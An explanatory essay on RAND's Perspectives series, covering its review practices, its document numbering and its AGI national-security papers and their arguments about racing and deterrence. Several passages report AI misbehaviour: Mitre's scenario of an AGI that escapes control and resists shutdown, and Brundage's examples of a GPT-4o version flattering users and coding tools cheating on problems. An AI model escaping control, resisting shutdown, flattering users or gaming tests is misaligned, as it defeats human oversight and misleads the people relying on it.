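# RAND Perspectives: the expert-opinion series that carries RAND's AGI papers

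## What the Perspectives series is and how it differs from RAND's research reports

RAND is a nonprofit policy research organisation in the United States, founded in 1948 by its own account and funded through a mix of sponsored research and philanthropy. It sorts its catalogue, which it puts at more than 20,000 products, into series. The main series consists of research reports, numbered with the prefix RR. Another series, Perspectives, has the prefix PE and consists of short papers in which experts give their judgement on a policy question. Since 2025 RAND has published much of its writing on artificial general intelligence and national security as Perspectives, so it matters how much checking these papers receive.

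Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. RAND's writers do not share a more precise definition. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of essays written for RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. The editors did not ask for a particular definition, and most contributors settled on a system that does a general range of valuable tasks at or above human level, with some autonomy.

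### The name and the format

The series is at least twelve years old, though its first year is unclear. In April 2014, Kaye and Martini (2014) published *The days after a deal with Iran*, on how Israel and Saudi Arabia might respond to a nuclear agreement. A library catalogue at Texas A&M University lists it as PE-122 in a series named "Perspective (Rand Corporation)". The number suggests that the series began earlier, unless RAND started numbering at around 100.

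RAND has since swapped the phrases "Perspective" and "Expert Insights" on the series' covers. On the cover of Geist and Lohn (2018), *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, the series title was "Perspective", and the line beneath it read "Expert insights on a timely policy issue". On covers from 2025 and 2026, the title is "Expert Insights" and the line beneath it reads "Perspective on a timely policy issue". RAND had made the switch by September 2025, when it published the essay collection by Kreps and colleagues under the new label. The online catalogue Policy Commons also files a paper by Posard, Helmus and colleagues under Expert Insights, but its record has no date. The series kept its PE numbers and the word "perspectives" in its web addresses. RAND also uses the new label for some things outside the series, such as testimony to Congress, so the PE number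 is a more reliable way to identify a paper in the series.

Most of the papers are short by RAND's standards. Geist and Lohn's has 26 pages, Posard and colleagues' has 24, and a paper on AI governance by Pokhriyal, Najera and colleagues has 21. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) has 39 pages, and the 2025 essay collection is longer. A research report by Redden, Matthews and colleagues has 214. Policy Commons, which records a "RAND type" for each document, lists the Redden study as a report and the Posard and Pokhriyal papers as commentary.

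Some Perspectives involve more research than the word "commentary" suggests. Geist and Lohn drew on three workshops that RAND held in May and June 2017, with 16, 19 and 15 participants. The first group, many of them RAND researchers, took four imagined nuclear crises, such as the collapse of an arms treaty with Russia, and filled in the forces on each side to find uses of AI that might tempt a nuclear state. The second workshop brought together AI researchers and nuclear specialists. One subgroup, mostly nuclear experts, concluded that AI could let a state track and target an enemy's retaliatory forces. Another, which included a prominent expert on fooling neural networks, replied that the enemy could always trick such a system. At the third workshop, RAND asked policy practitioners what they would do about the issues raised in the first two.

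That is real work, but it is still a record of what some knowledgeable people thought during a discussion. The participants are anonymous under the Chatham House Rule, so readers cannot check who held which view or whether different participants would have split differently.

Winkler, Marler and colleagues (2019) describe the genre most plainly in *Reflections on the Future of Warfare and Implications for Personnel Policies*, where they write that a Perspective exists to give "an informed view on a timely topic of interest". They based theirs on a one-day workshop in 2017 and academic literature. In an opening that would be odd for a research report, they call the result informed speculation, warn that it has its own biases, and describe their choice of themes as subjective.

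### What RAND promises about review

RAND describes the series in a sentence or two on each publication's web page. Two papers from its AGI researchers share two authors, which makes it easy to compare Perspectives with the research reports.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, October 2025) is a research report on six runs of a crisis game. The players learn that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend US$200 billion on reaching AGI within twelve months, and then that a leading US company believes it has already reached AGI and wants government support. In a note on the report's page, RAND promises "rigorous peer review" for every paper in the series to safeguard quality and objectivity. RAND itself recruits other experts to criticize each draft, and no outside journal takes part.

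*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, March 2026) is a Perspective about what people would need in place before they could safely enjoy the benefits of AI. The note on its page adds only that the series "presents perspectives on timely policy issues", and does not mention review.

It is hard to establish whether RAND once promised more for Perspectives than it does now. Geist and Lohn's paper contains no such promise at the front or the back, and they thank two colleagues for guidance but name no reviewer. The opening pages of Winkler and colleagues' paper contain no such promise either. But RAND makes its peer-review promise for research reports on its website, and the current site can't show what RAND once promised there for Perspectives, because RAND has since changed the text on the pages for old papers. Its page for the 2014 Iran paper, for example,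 has today's Expert Insights sentence word for word, under a label that RAND introduced later.

### How much review individual papers got

The lack of a promise of review is weak evidence that a Perspective wasn't reviewed. The acknowledgements are better evidence, and they vary a good deal from one Perspective to the next.

Jackson's paper, PE-A4718-1, did have a peer reviewer, Asad Ramzanali, whom Jackson credits with input that improved the text. Jackson also names nine RAND colleagues who helped with the argument or with Chinese policy, and he thanks Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic AI model he used to explore framings and brainstorm ideas. The paper argues that resilience gives a country a competitive edge. Four months earlier, Ramzanali and Ganesh Sitaraman had published another Perspective on AI resilience, which Jackson cites. Ramzanali therefore knew the subject well and presumably needed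 little persuading that it deserved attention. His review was a real check, but a reviewer who doubted the premise would have tested the paper harder.

The essay collection, PE-A4155-1, went through a lighter process. According to a footnote in the introduction, the editors formatted the papers, checked the spelling and edited lightly for consistency and readability, but otherwise present them "as submitted". The acknowledgements thank five people for support and identify none as a reviewer. Someone may have commented on drafts before they were submitted, but the footnote makes it unlikely that contributors had to change their papers in response to a reviewer's objections, as is usual. The collection has a different safeguard, since the contributors disagree with one another and the editors point out where.

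By comparison, the 2025 research report RR-A3034-2 acknowledges two peer reviewers, only slightly more than the Expert Insights paper with one. The difference is larger between that paper and the one that had a spelling check, though both carry the Expert Insights label. Three documents are a small sample, but they show that "less formally reviewed" describes RAND's promise for the series better than it describes any given paper. A reader who wants to know how a particular Perspective was reviewed has to check its acknowledgements.

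RAND has rules that apply to everything it publishes. Its *Standards for High-Quality and Objective Research and Analysis* date from 1997 and were last revised in 2022. Their six headings are engagement, inclusion, relevance, rigor, transparency and legitimacy. RAND frames the standards as commitments and provides guidance for the start of a project, the middle and the review of the finished product. Under transparency, for example, a team should set out its sources of support, assumptions, methods and limitations as far as is feasible. RAND's *Research Integrity* page also lists staff training, screening of projects for conflicts of interest and mandatory disclosure.

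Readers of a Perspective can therefore expect to learn who paid for it and that RAND has looked for conflicts of interest. But in the standards RAND sets no minimum number of reviewers, does not require that any of them come from outside the author's circle, and does not distinguish between series. RAND also asks for "good, replicable science" under the rigor heading, which fits opinion papers badly because an essay on how governments would behave in a race to AGI has no result that anyone could replicate.

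The essay collection carries RAND's standard assurance that research publications go through a "robust and exacting quality-assurance process", a few pages before the footnote about printing the papers as submitted. Both statements can be true if the process consisted mostly of choosing good authors and screening for conflicts of interest. In that case, the assurance gives readers almost no evidence that anyone tried to refute the arguments.

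### Reading the numbers

RAND's document numbers show which series a document belongs to. In PE-A4718-1, PE is the document type, A4718 is the project, and 1 marks the project's first item. The second, RR-A4718-2, is a research report by Michael Vermeer and Jackson on internet cutoff switches as a local emergency response to damaging AI incidents. The two share a project, a year and an author, but RAND promises peer review for only one of them. The prefix therefore doesn't indicate a document's subject, and RAND doesn't reserve one series for serious AI work and the other for lighter topics.

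Older Perspectives had simple running numbers. The Iran paper of 2014 was PE-122, Geist and Lohn's was PE-296 in 2018, and Winkler and colleagues' was PE-324 in 2019. If RAND assigned these numbers in order, it published about 200 Perspectives in roughly five years, or about 40 a year. The newer project-based numbers can't be used for even this rough estimate. Michael Mazarr's PE-A3691-14, for example, is the fourteenth item in a project, and the other thirteen could be any kind of publication.

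### The AI papers

The series has covered AI since at least December 2017, when Osoba (2017) took up the subject in *The Risks of Artificial Intelligence to Security and the Future of Work*. Geist and Lohn followed a few months later. Contributors now take the most advanced forms of AI more seriously. Geist and Lohn considered superintelligence, meaning machines that improve themselves beyond human understanding or control, but set it aside as having "only limited relevance for the future of nuclear warfare", reasoning that it would remake the world entirely and either save or destroy humanity. By 2025 RAND was commissioning whole collections on AGI, and Geist co-wrote the March 2026 paper on AGI strategy.

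The dates below come from the papers themselves and from Jackson's reference list. The sorting is a matter of judgement.

- AI governance and national policy: Jeffrey Ding's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (September 2025), Mazarr's *A New Age of Nations* (January 2026), and Ramzanali and Sitaraman's *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (March 2026). Pokhriyal and colleagues' paper belongs here too, though its catalogue record has no date.
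- Frontier AI, meaning the most capable current systems: *Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks of AI Agents*, by Patricia Paskov and colleagues (February 2026).
- AGI and security: the essay collection by Kreps and colleagues (September 2025), *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* by Predd and colleagues (March 2026), *The AGI Rideout Strategy* by David Frelinger and Karl Mueller (April 2026), and Jackson's paper (July 2026).

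That makes at least eight dated AI papers, and probably more, in the eleven months from September 2025 to July 2026. Half of the eight are on AGI and security. Jackson's paper could also go in the first group, since it is mostly about frequent, moderate accidents and much less about the arrival of AGI.

A full count would require a list of Perspectives by topic, which RAND's listing for its AGI researchers does not provide. That listing, the *Research and Commentary* page, shows 75 results but mixes publications of every type with commentary, so it can't be used to work out AI's share of the series either. The series still covers a wide range of subjects. *Student Veterans and the 90/10 Rule*, for instance, is a Perspective about for-profit colleges and federal money for student veterans.

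### The Center for the Geopolitics of AGI

Many of the AGI papers come from one unit, which in September 2025 was the Geopolitics of AGI Initiative, part of RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. By July 2026 it had become a separate center within the Global and Emerging Risks division, according to Jackson's paper. The center's purpose, according to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* page, is to help decisionmakers prepare for AGI's possible effects on national security and geopolitics. It chooses its own projects and funds them from RAND's operating income and philanthropic gifts.

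It works on strategy, practical planning, and finding common analytic ground among people who disagree about timelines and definitions. It also runs the "Day After" games, and *Infinite Potential* describes one of their scenarios. According to RAND, there have been hundreds of simulations so far.

The center has published at least four accounts of the games as research reports, which RAND promises are peer reviewed. They cover the Chinese moonshot, a robot insurgency, a cyber surprise, and a scenario about business and civil society. It has published much of its advice on strategy as Perspectives, including Frelinger and Mueller's plan for getting through the transition to AGI. The split is not perfect, since the paper on internet cutoff switches is a research report that concerns policy. But a government official who reads one of the center's proposals for what to do about AGI will often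 be reading a Perspective, for which RAND makes a weaker promise about review.

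## Why the AGI papers see a security problem, and where they disagree about the race

RAND's case for treating AGI as a security matter goes back to PE-A3691-4, a Perspective that Jim Mitre and Joel Predd published in February 2025. A month later, Mitre (2025) gave a Senate subcommittee a short version under the same title, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. Mitre and Predd list five kinds of problems AGI could cause if it arrived, but they don't try to show that it is coming.

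### The five problems

A wonder weapon, the first item on the list, is any AGI-enabled capability that would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Mitre's example is a system so good at exploiting holes in an enemy's cyberdefences that its owner could launch a "splendid first cyber strike" and leave the enemy unable to reply in kind. The first state to get a wonder weapon might gain a lasting lead, which gives every state a reason to hurry. Mitre later added another capability that did not exist yet either, a tool that accurately predicts how complex situations will turn out. SMA's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) summarises the June 2025 talk in which he described it.

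AGI could also shift the balance of power more slowly, as armed forces adopt it. For example, it might change whether it is easier to hide forces or to find them, or whether a few precise weapons are more effective than many cheap ones. Mitre draws here on the history of military innovation, in which adopting a technology well has mattered more than inventing it. That is in some tension with the worry about wonder weapons, because if adoption decides the outcome, a state that reaches AGI second can still come out ahead.

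AGI could also help people who want to build weapons of mass destruction but don't know how. Mitre warns of a "malicious mentor", an AGI that explains each step of making, say, virulent malware and puts it in context. He grants that building a weapon takes more than knowing how, but he expects AI agents to take over some of the practical tasks as well.

The fourth problem is an AGI that acts on its own. Mitre imagines one with advanced programming skills that "breaks out of the box" and operates across the internet beyond human control. If it is misaligned, meaning it acts in ways its designers did not intend, it could cause harm without anyone ordering it to. In the extreme case, it would resist being turned off because that would stop it from reaching its objective.

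Instability, the last problem, can arise even if AGI doesn't exist. States that expect a rival to gain a decisive lead may arm themselves or attack early, and they will act on their beliefs about the rival's progress, whether or not those beliefs are correct.

Mitre offers the list as a "rubric" for judging whether a defence strategy deals with AGI. It gives no dates or probabilities, so it isn't a forecast. The rubric is useful mainly because progress on one problem could make another worse, a point Mitre stressed, according to SMA. For instance, a crash programme to get wonder weapons first would alarm rivals and leave less time to check that the system does what its makers intend.

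Mitre says only that AGI is plausible and that experts dispute the pace. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd defend planning for it anyway, because a government that assumed AGI would not arrive might find itself "intellectually bankrupt the moment AGI arrives". This is a good reason to think about AGI, which takes few resources, but a poor reason to adopt any particular expensive measure, because a government would first need some idea of how likely each problem is. Mitre and Predd do not rank the problems.

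### Kreps and Brundage on speed

In the 2025 essay collection she wrote with colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the wait for AGI is more dangerous than its arrival. She builds on the political scientist Robert Jervis's work on the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself can make others feel less safe, especially when they can't tell defence from offence. The United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962 while deeply unsure of each other. AI is harder to assess than nuclear weapons because outsiders can count missiles, while progress in AI happens in code, datasets and private computing clusters, many of them owned by companies with their own timetables. The longer the wait, the more chances states have to misjudge one another.

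Kreps prefers a faster race, provided rivals can see how it is going. She asks for moderate openness, such as published test results and some indication of how much computing power each developer uses, but not source code. She also expects AGI itself to help, because leaders could use it to simulate how a blockade or sanctions would play out. If rival governments' systems gave similar forecasts, the governments would be less likely to misread each other.

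Kreps's argument depends much more on transparency than on speed. A fast race in secret would combine rapid change with the uncertainty she fears. She concedes that a state that opens up while its rival hides may lose out, and the closer the race, the more that loss would hurt. Better forecasts discourage a war that both sides would lose, but a government that learns it would win has less reason to hold back.

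Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, thinks speed is itself the problem. Companies gain from being first and safety work takes time, so they skimp on it. He points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all said in their safety policies that they might relax safeguards if competitors did. Companies had once held some models back for many months before release, but by 2025 they were typically describing outside tests that lasted days or weeks. He allows that better procedures explain some of this change, but not all of it, because companies were not releasing fewer models with faults they knew about or could easily have found. For example, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and users reported that coding tools were cheating on problems.

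Brundage expects the damage to grow from bad products to international crises as systems become more capable. One such crisis is a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides react to each other faster than people can step in, as happened on the stock market in the flash crash of 2010. Another is a preventive attack on a rival that seems close to an unstoppable capability. The Cold War powers had years to develop ideas such as mutually assured destruction, but Brundage thinks the situation in AI could change within weeks or months.

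His evidence for corner-cutting comes from companies selling products, though, and he has much less evidence that governments would be as careless with weapons. He admits that armed forces buy slowly and strongly favour human control. He predicts that competition will weaken that caution, which is plausible, but armed forces have different habits from software companies.

Much of Brundage's urgency also depends on his forecast that by the end of 2027, computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people, unless someone makes a serious effort to prevent it. Kreps assumes full AGI is 15 to 30 years away.

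The measurements so far support Brundage. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), the evaluation group METR estimated that public models succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and METR estimates that it now doubles about every 3.6 months. If that pace held until the end of 2027, the figure would reach roughly 350 hours, or almost nine working weeks.

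But METR's tasks are largely software tasks, the 27-hour figure is for tasks with checkable answers, and succeeding half the time is well short of doing a job better than a person. Brundage has also been too early before, when he expected AI to be superhuman in almost all aspects of coding and mathematics by the end of 2025. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports a best score of 49.1 percent on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a software project's maintainer would accept a model's changes. Brundage's 2027 date looks reachable for software and uncertain for other office work, and Kreps's window looks much too long.

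A shorter wait should be good news on Kreps's account. But her plan depends on rivals being able to see capabilities, and METR also finds that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

### Fearon on what AGI can't undo

James Fearon, a political scientist, doubts that reaching AGI first would let one great power dominate another. He argues that nuclear weapons already make even a weak state dangerous to invade if it can destroy some of the invader's cities. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, yet the United States can't safely depose its government. To change that, AGI would have to enable either a first strike that disarms the enemy completely or a nearly perfect defence against nuclear attack.

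To carry out a disarming strike, an attacker has to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores of weapons at about the same time. AGI might improve the search, but the attack would still depend on thousands of uncertain steps involving sensors, missiles and people. If a hypothetical plan had 1,000 steps that all had to work, and each independently worked 99.9 percent of the time, the plan would work about 37 percent of the time. For the plan to work 99 percent of the time, each step could fail only about once in 100,000 tries. A real attacker would do better by building in spares, though these add hardware that can fail.

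The attacker couldn't learn the true odds beforehand either, because nobody can rehearse the destruction of a rival's arsenal. Air traffic control is also very complicated, but people run it every day and learn from what goes wrong. An AGI could simulate the attack, but the simulation would rest on assumptions that couldn't be tested until the real attack.

The defender can also respond by deploying decoys, disconnecting its command systems from outside networks, or choosing an attack route by flipping a coin. No intelligence could predict the flip, because it would lack the physical information needed. Fearon relays a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai if AGI ever made the oceans transparent. A state could also get around a missile shield by smuggling bombs into the enemy's country, as traffickers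 smuggle drugs. Russia's concern about American missile defence already seems to have contributed to its work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo.

The points about complexity and testing are strong, and they would apply even to an AGI much cleverer than people. The point about countermeasures is weaker, because a defender has to notice the threat and then needs time to harden its networks or build decoys. If Brundage is right about the pace, a state could be exposed for a while. Complexity would still make an attack very risky then, but that only deters a leader who understands the risk. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and sees more risk in a crisis where each side fears that the other will attack first.

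His conclusion is also limited to conquering nuclear-armed states or coercing them over their vital interests. He accepts that better AI targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan, so a state could lose a great deal to a rival's AGI and still keep its nuclear deterrent.

Fearon finds two of the problems on Mitre and Predd's list, wonder weapons and systemic shifts, too unlikely to justify an all-out arms race or attacks on a rival's AI programme. He would give more attention to non-experts with weapons of mass destruction, and some to instability. A government that releases a pathogen risks retaliation and infecting its own people, but individuals may not care about either. Fearon takes it as obvious that if AGI let anyone on Earth make a deadly, infectious pathogen, more than one of 8 billion people would try. The difficulty of producing and delivering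 a weapon at scale may have held such people back so far, and a pathogen that spreads by itself would get round that. It is less clear whether AI can help anyone design one, and Fearon cites a review that found experts still divided. He also expects AGI to help small groups spread distrust, which would make it harder for governments to deal with any of the other problems.

He has no considered view on artificial entities. This is a large gap in his argument for calm, because nuclear deterrence offers no obvious protection against an AI system that escapes its developers' control.

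### The race as a game

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) turns the argument about racing into a mathematical game between the United States and China. In the simplest version, they play once and end up sabotaging each other, even though mutual cooperation would give the most economic growth. The payoffs below are an illustration, not Root's own figures, and each pair lists the American payoff first.

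| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **US cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **US sabotages** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China cooperates, the United States gets 5 by sabotaging and 3 by cooperating. If China sabotages, the United States gets 1 by sabotaging and 0 by cooperating. Sabotage is better either way, and the same is true for China, so both sabotage and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and mutual sabotage is an equilibrium because neither side can do better by changing course alone.

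Repeating the game can sustain cooperation. Suppose each side cooperates until the other sabotages, and then sabotages forever. Let *d* be how much a side values the next round compared with the present one. Cooperating throughout is worth 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + …, or 3/(1 − *d*). Sabotaging yields 5 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Cooperating is worth at least as much as sabotaging when *d* is one half or more.

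Yet Root counts repetition among the things that make competition worse, along with wonder weapons and pre-emptive strikes. In the textbook result, repetition makes cooperation possible but not certain. Sabotage in every round is still an equilibrium, and the threat of punishment weakens if the game may soon end. Suppose a government values the next round at 0.8, but AGI has a 40 percent chance of arriving first and ending the game. The effective value of *d* is then 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48, which is too low to sustain cooperation.

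The same illustration shows why the other two factors make cooperation harder. If a wonder weapon raises the reward for betrayal from 5 to 9, each side has to value the next round at least three quarters as much as the present one for cooperation to hold, up from half. A pre-emptive strike is worse still if it leaves the victim unable to retaliate. An attacker that collects 5 now and 3 in every later round does better than it would by cooperating, however patient it is.

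Root argues that dangers both countries share, such as misuse or loss of control, could make it worthwhile for them to cooperate against the spread of AGI. Suppose any sabotage lowers both countries' payoffs by 3 because it raises the risk of disaster. A country that betrays a cooperative rival then gets 2, less than the 3 it would get by cooperating, so cooperation becomes stable even in a single round. Mutual sabotage is also stable, so each country still needs to trust that the other won't sabotage it.

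The payoffs drive all of these results, which makes it important to know where the switch happens. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND research report with two named reviewers, work it out for a similar game. Each country develops AGI either carefully or at an accelerated pace that neglects risk. The winner gets *A* and the other country gets *B*. A careful country facing an accelerating one wins with probability *x*, which is below one half. If anyone accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the added danger. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when

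(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating while its rival is careful. If, for illustration, *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 80, or 16. Both countries race if the loss from the shared danger is less than 16. If the loss is greater, mutual restraint is stable, but so is mutual racing.

Racing stays stable at any level of danger because holding back after a rival has started makes a country no safer. This follows from Abraham and colleagues' assumption that the expected damage is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. They acknowledge that a different assumption could change the strategies. With the numbers above, a country whose rival is racing would do better to stay careful if joining the race added more than 16 to the expected damage.

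### Whether the winner gets a decisive lead

The dispute therefore depends largely on the gap between *A* and *B*. If the first state to reach AGI gains a wonder weapon and keeps its lead, the gap is huge and even a dangerous race can look rational. Fearon's argument implies a smaller gap, at least between nuclear powers. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, also implies a smaller gap. It concludes that building AGI first would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. A state would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power at a reasonable cost, and it might sometimes fail.

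A large gap doesn't necessarily justify racing, however. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. They conclude that these assumptions make a race self-defeating, because it would raise the risk of great-power war and of losing control of the system. They think the two countries face a problem of trust, as in the version of Abraham and colleagues' game where restraint is stable.

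Nobody has observed the gap, so governments will act on their own estimates of it. Karl Mueller makes this point about perception in the 2025 collection, and Mitre makes it in his account of instability. It limits how reassuring Fearon's argument can be. Suppose the second country to reach AGI would really get 80, and the shared danger subtracts 10. The true gain from accelerating against a careful rival is only 4, so mutual restraint would be stable. If both governments believe the second country would get 20, they see a gain of 16 and race, and each ends up 10 worse off than if both had been careful.

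## What the AGI papers advise governments to do

RAND researchers have repeatedly discussed a proposal from outside the organisation. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states can stop each other from grabbing AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any attempt. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

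### Deterrence by sabotage

They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. If a state tries to be the first to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, its rivals have a reason to stop it. The state could lose control of the system, which would endanger every country, or keep control and have its rivals at its mercy. The rivals have many ways to stop the project, such as getting insiders to tamper with training data, hacking in to quietly spoil a training run or, as a last resort, firing missiles at the data centre. Building the data centre underground could take three to five times as long as building a normal one, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and insiders.

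Hendrycks and colleagues think states already live under this threat and should make it more stable. They want governments to spell out the steps of escalation, place data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them. They also want inspections, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs consumer services. They consider this urgent largely because AI systems could take over all the research needed to build their successors. If that made research ten times faster, a decade of progress would take one year.

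RAND's Michael Mazarr rejects the MAIM plan in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He doubts that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be good enough to justify starting a war, since there is no obvious threshold for attacking. Each side would watch the other with near paranoia. He adds that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence by relying on a standing threat to attack first, when each side's ability to retaliate after an attack was what kept the peace.

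*Superintelligence Strategy* contains partial answers to this. Hendrycks and colleagues expect cyberattacks to make missiles unnecessary, and they think the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections that could supply the missing information. They also see an advantage in the unpredictability of training runs, which makes sabotage easier to hide. But hidden sabotage is a poor deterrent, because a victim that blames bad luck will try again. Open sabotage sends a clearer message but brings back the risk of war.

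Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* presents the argument as two claims. The first is that great powers will worry about their survival if a rival alone gets superintelligence, and the second is that they will use force to prevent this. The first claim is much easier to believe than the second, because states have often feared a rising rival without attacking it.

### Mueller's three approaches

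In his essay for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller identifies three approaches a state can take to keep a rival from attacking its AI projects and finds problems with all of them.

"Protect and preempt" means making an attack look unlikely to succeed. A government can harden data centres, hide them, or keep spare capacity, including in allied countries. The government pays for most of this up front, and an attacker can look for whatever is left unprotected. Mueller also points out that an attack with a tiny chance of success is still worth trying if it costs almost nothing, as some attacks on AI projects would. The approach can include striking the rival's offensive forces first, which might start the war the government wanted to avoid.

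To "threaten and respond" is to deter an attack by threatening to retaliate. This could be cheaper for the United States, which already pays for armed forces meant to deter China. But a threat to damage the rival's AI sector in return may not be enough, because a state that is losing the race might gladly accept the exchange, which Mueller compares to giving up a rook to take a queen. A harsher threat is harder to believe when the original attack was small.

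Covert attacks weaken the approach further, because a government can't retaliate until it knows whom to blame. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker expects to gain 20 from sabotage and to lose 100 if the victim retaliates. If the victim is certain to identify it, the attacker ends up 80 worse off. If the attacker thinks it has only a 10 percent chance of being identified, its expected loss from retaliation is 10, and the sabotage looks worthwhile. Mueller suggests that attacks small enough to hide may also do less damage, but Hendrycks and colleagues think some cyberattacks could severely disrupt a project and leave few signs.

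To "reassure and reward" is to make peace look better than attacking. Mueller warns that Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the race could feel the kind of strategic desperation that led Japan to launch a disastrous war in 1941. The remedies range from joint work by American and Chinese firms to deliberately leaving American AI infrastructure exposed. He calls making China enthusiastic about American AI leadership an ambitious goal at present and warns that reputations change slowly.

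The approaches also conflict. A state can't be both well protected and vulnerable enough to reassure a rival, and sharing technology to calm a rival also makes that rival better able to attack. Mueller therefore favors measures that help one approach without harming the others, such as spare capacity, better tools for tracing attacks, and talks with China about shared risks.

A RAND exercise gives some support to Mueller's point that leaders will act on what they believe about AGI. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report that participants who expected AGI to bring a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the US government's normal processes. So Mueller advises the country in the lead not to oversell AGI's military potential. He concedes that Washington has little influence over this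 compared with companies that need to attract investors. RAND's own papers on wonder weapons probably also raise expectations of what AGI can do militarily.

Mueller also allows that China might not want to attack, because it could let the Americans get to AGI first and then use the technology better than they do. In that case, the United States should worry more about spies than about saboteurs.

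### Riding out the transition

Mueller has since worked on a fuller strategy with David Frelinger, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026). It is inspired by the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry between the superpowers. In nuclear strategy, a force can ride out an attack if it can survive and still strike back. A country with such a force doesn't have to launch at the first warning, and its enemy gains little by attacking first.

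For the transition to AGI, Frelinger and Mueller propose that the United States make its AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons as these evolve. Their priority is to avoid a strategic disaster and keep options open, whatever course AGI takes. The strategy does not aim to win the race or to slow it, because they think an all-out race is dangerous but do not want to disrupt American progress.

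The Cold War model is the weakest part. The RAND essay *Time Allowed for Adaptation in Nuclear Strategy—That Won't Hold for AGI* suggests that the United States and its rivals may have to build deliberately what was taken for granted in the nuclear era. To counter a new weapon, a country has to find out about it and build a defence before the owner uses it. If a rival's AI produced new weapons every few months, the defender would probably need AI nearly as good to keep up. A country that follows the Rideout strategy doesn't have to win the race, but it probably has to avoid falling far behind.

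Mazarr makes that requirement explicit in a similar strategy, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would pledge not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States would watch its rivals closely and invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind. Most important, it would build resilience across society, from cybersecurity to disaster recovery. He thinks this can work because superintelligence will arrive through "a thousand incremental steps", at different times in different fields, and many of its advantages will take years to have practical effects. The expectation of delay seems right for medicines and factories, which need testing and construction, but is less convincing for cyberattacks, which don't need either.

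*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes another RAND exercise. Participants wanted the ability to analyze AI and cyber incidents quickly, tougher critical infrastructure, and a detailed response plan, all in place before a crisis began.

### Jackson on winning slowly

Jackson gives governments a more selfish reason to invest in resilience. He starts from Charles Perrow's argument in *Normal Accidents* that failures in complex, tightly linked systems interact in unforeseen ways, so safety devices cannot prevent every accident. Firms are now putting AI agents, which act quickly, into systems that were already complex and tightly linked. Jackson therefore measures success by net benefit, meaning AI's gains minus the losses from accidents, misuse and social disruption. A country that reaches advanced AI second can still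 benefit more than the first if it keeps those losses lower.

In a hypothetical example, the leader gains 100 a year from AI and loses 40 to accidents and disruption, for a net 60. Its rival starts two years later, gains 80 a year and loses 10, for a net 70.

| End of year | Leader's total | Rival's total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 120 | 0 |
| 7 | 420 | 350 |
| 14 | 840 | 840 |
| 20 | 1,200 | 1,260 |

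The rival draws level at the end of year 14 and leads from then on, but small changes in the assumptions greatly affect this result. If the rival loses 15 a year, it doesn't draw level until year 26. If the leader learns from its accidents and cuts its losses to 30, the rival never catches up. The rival also never catches up if both countries can reinvest their net gains at more than about 8 percent a year, because the leader's head start then grows too fast.

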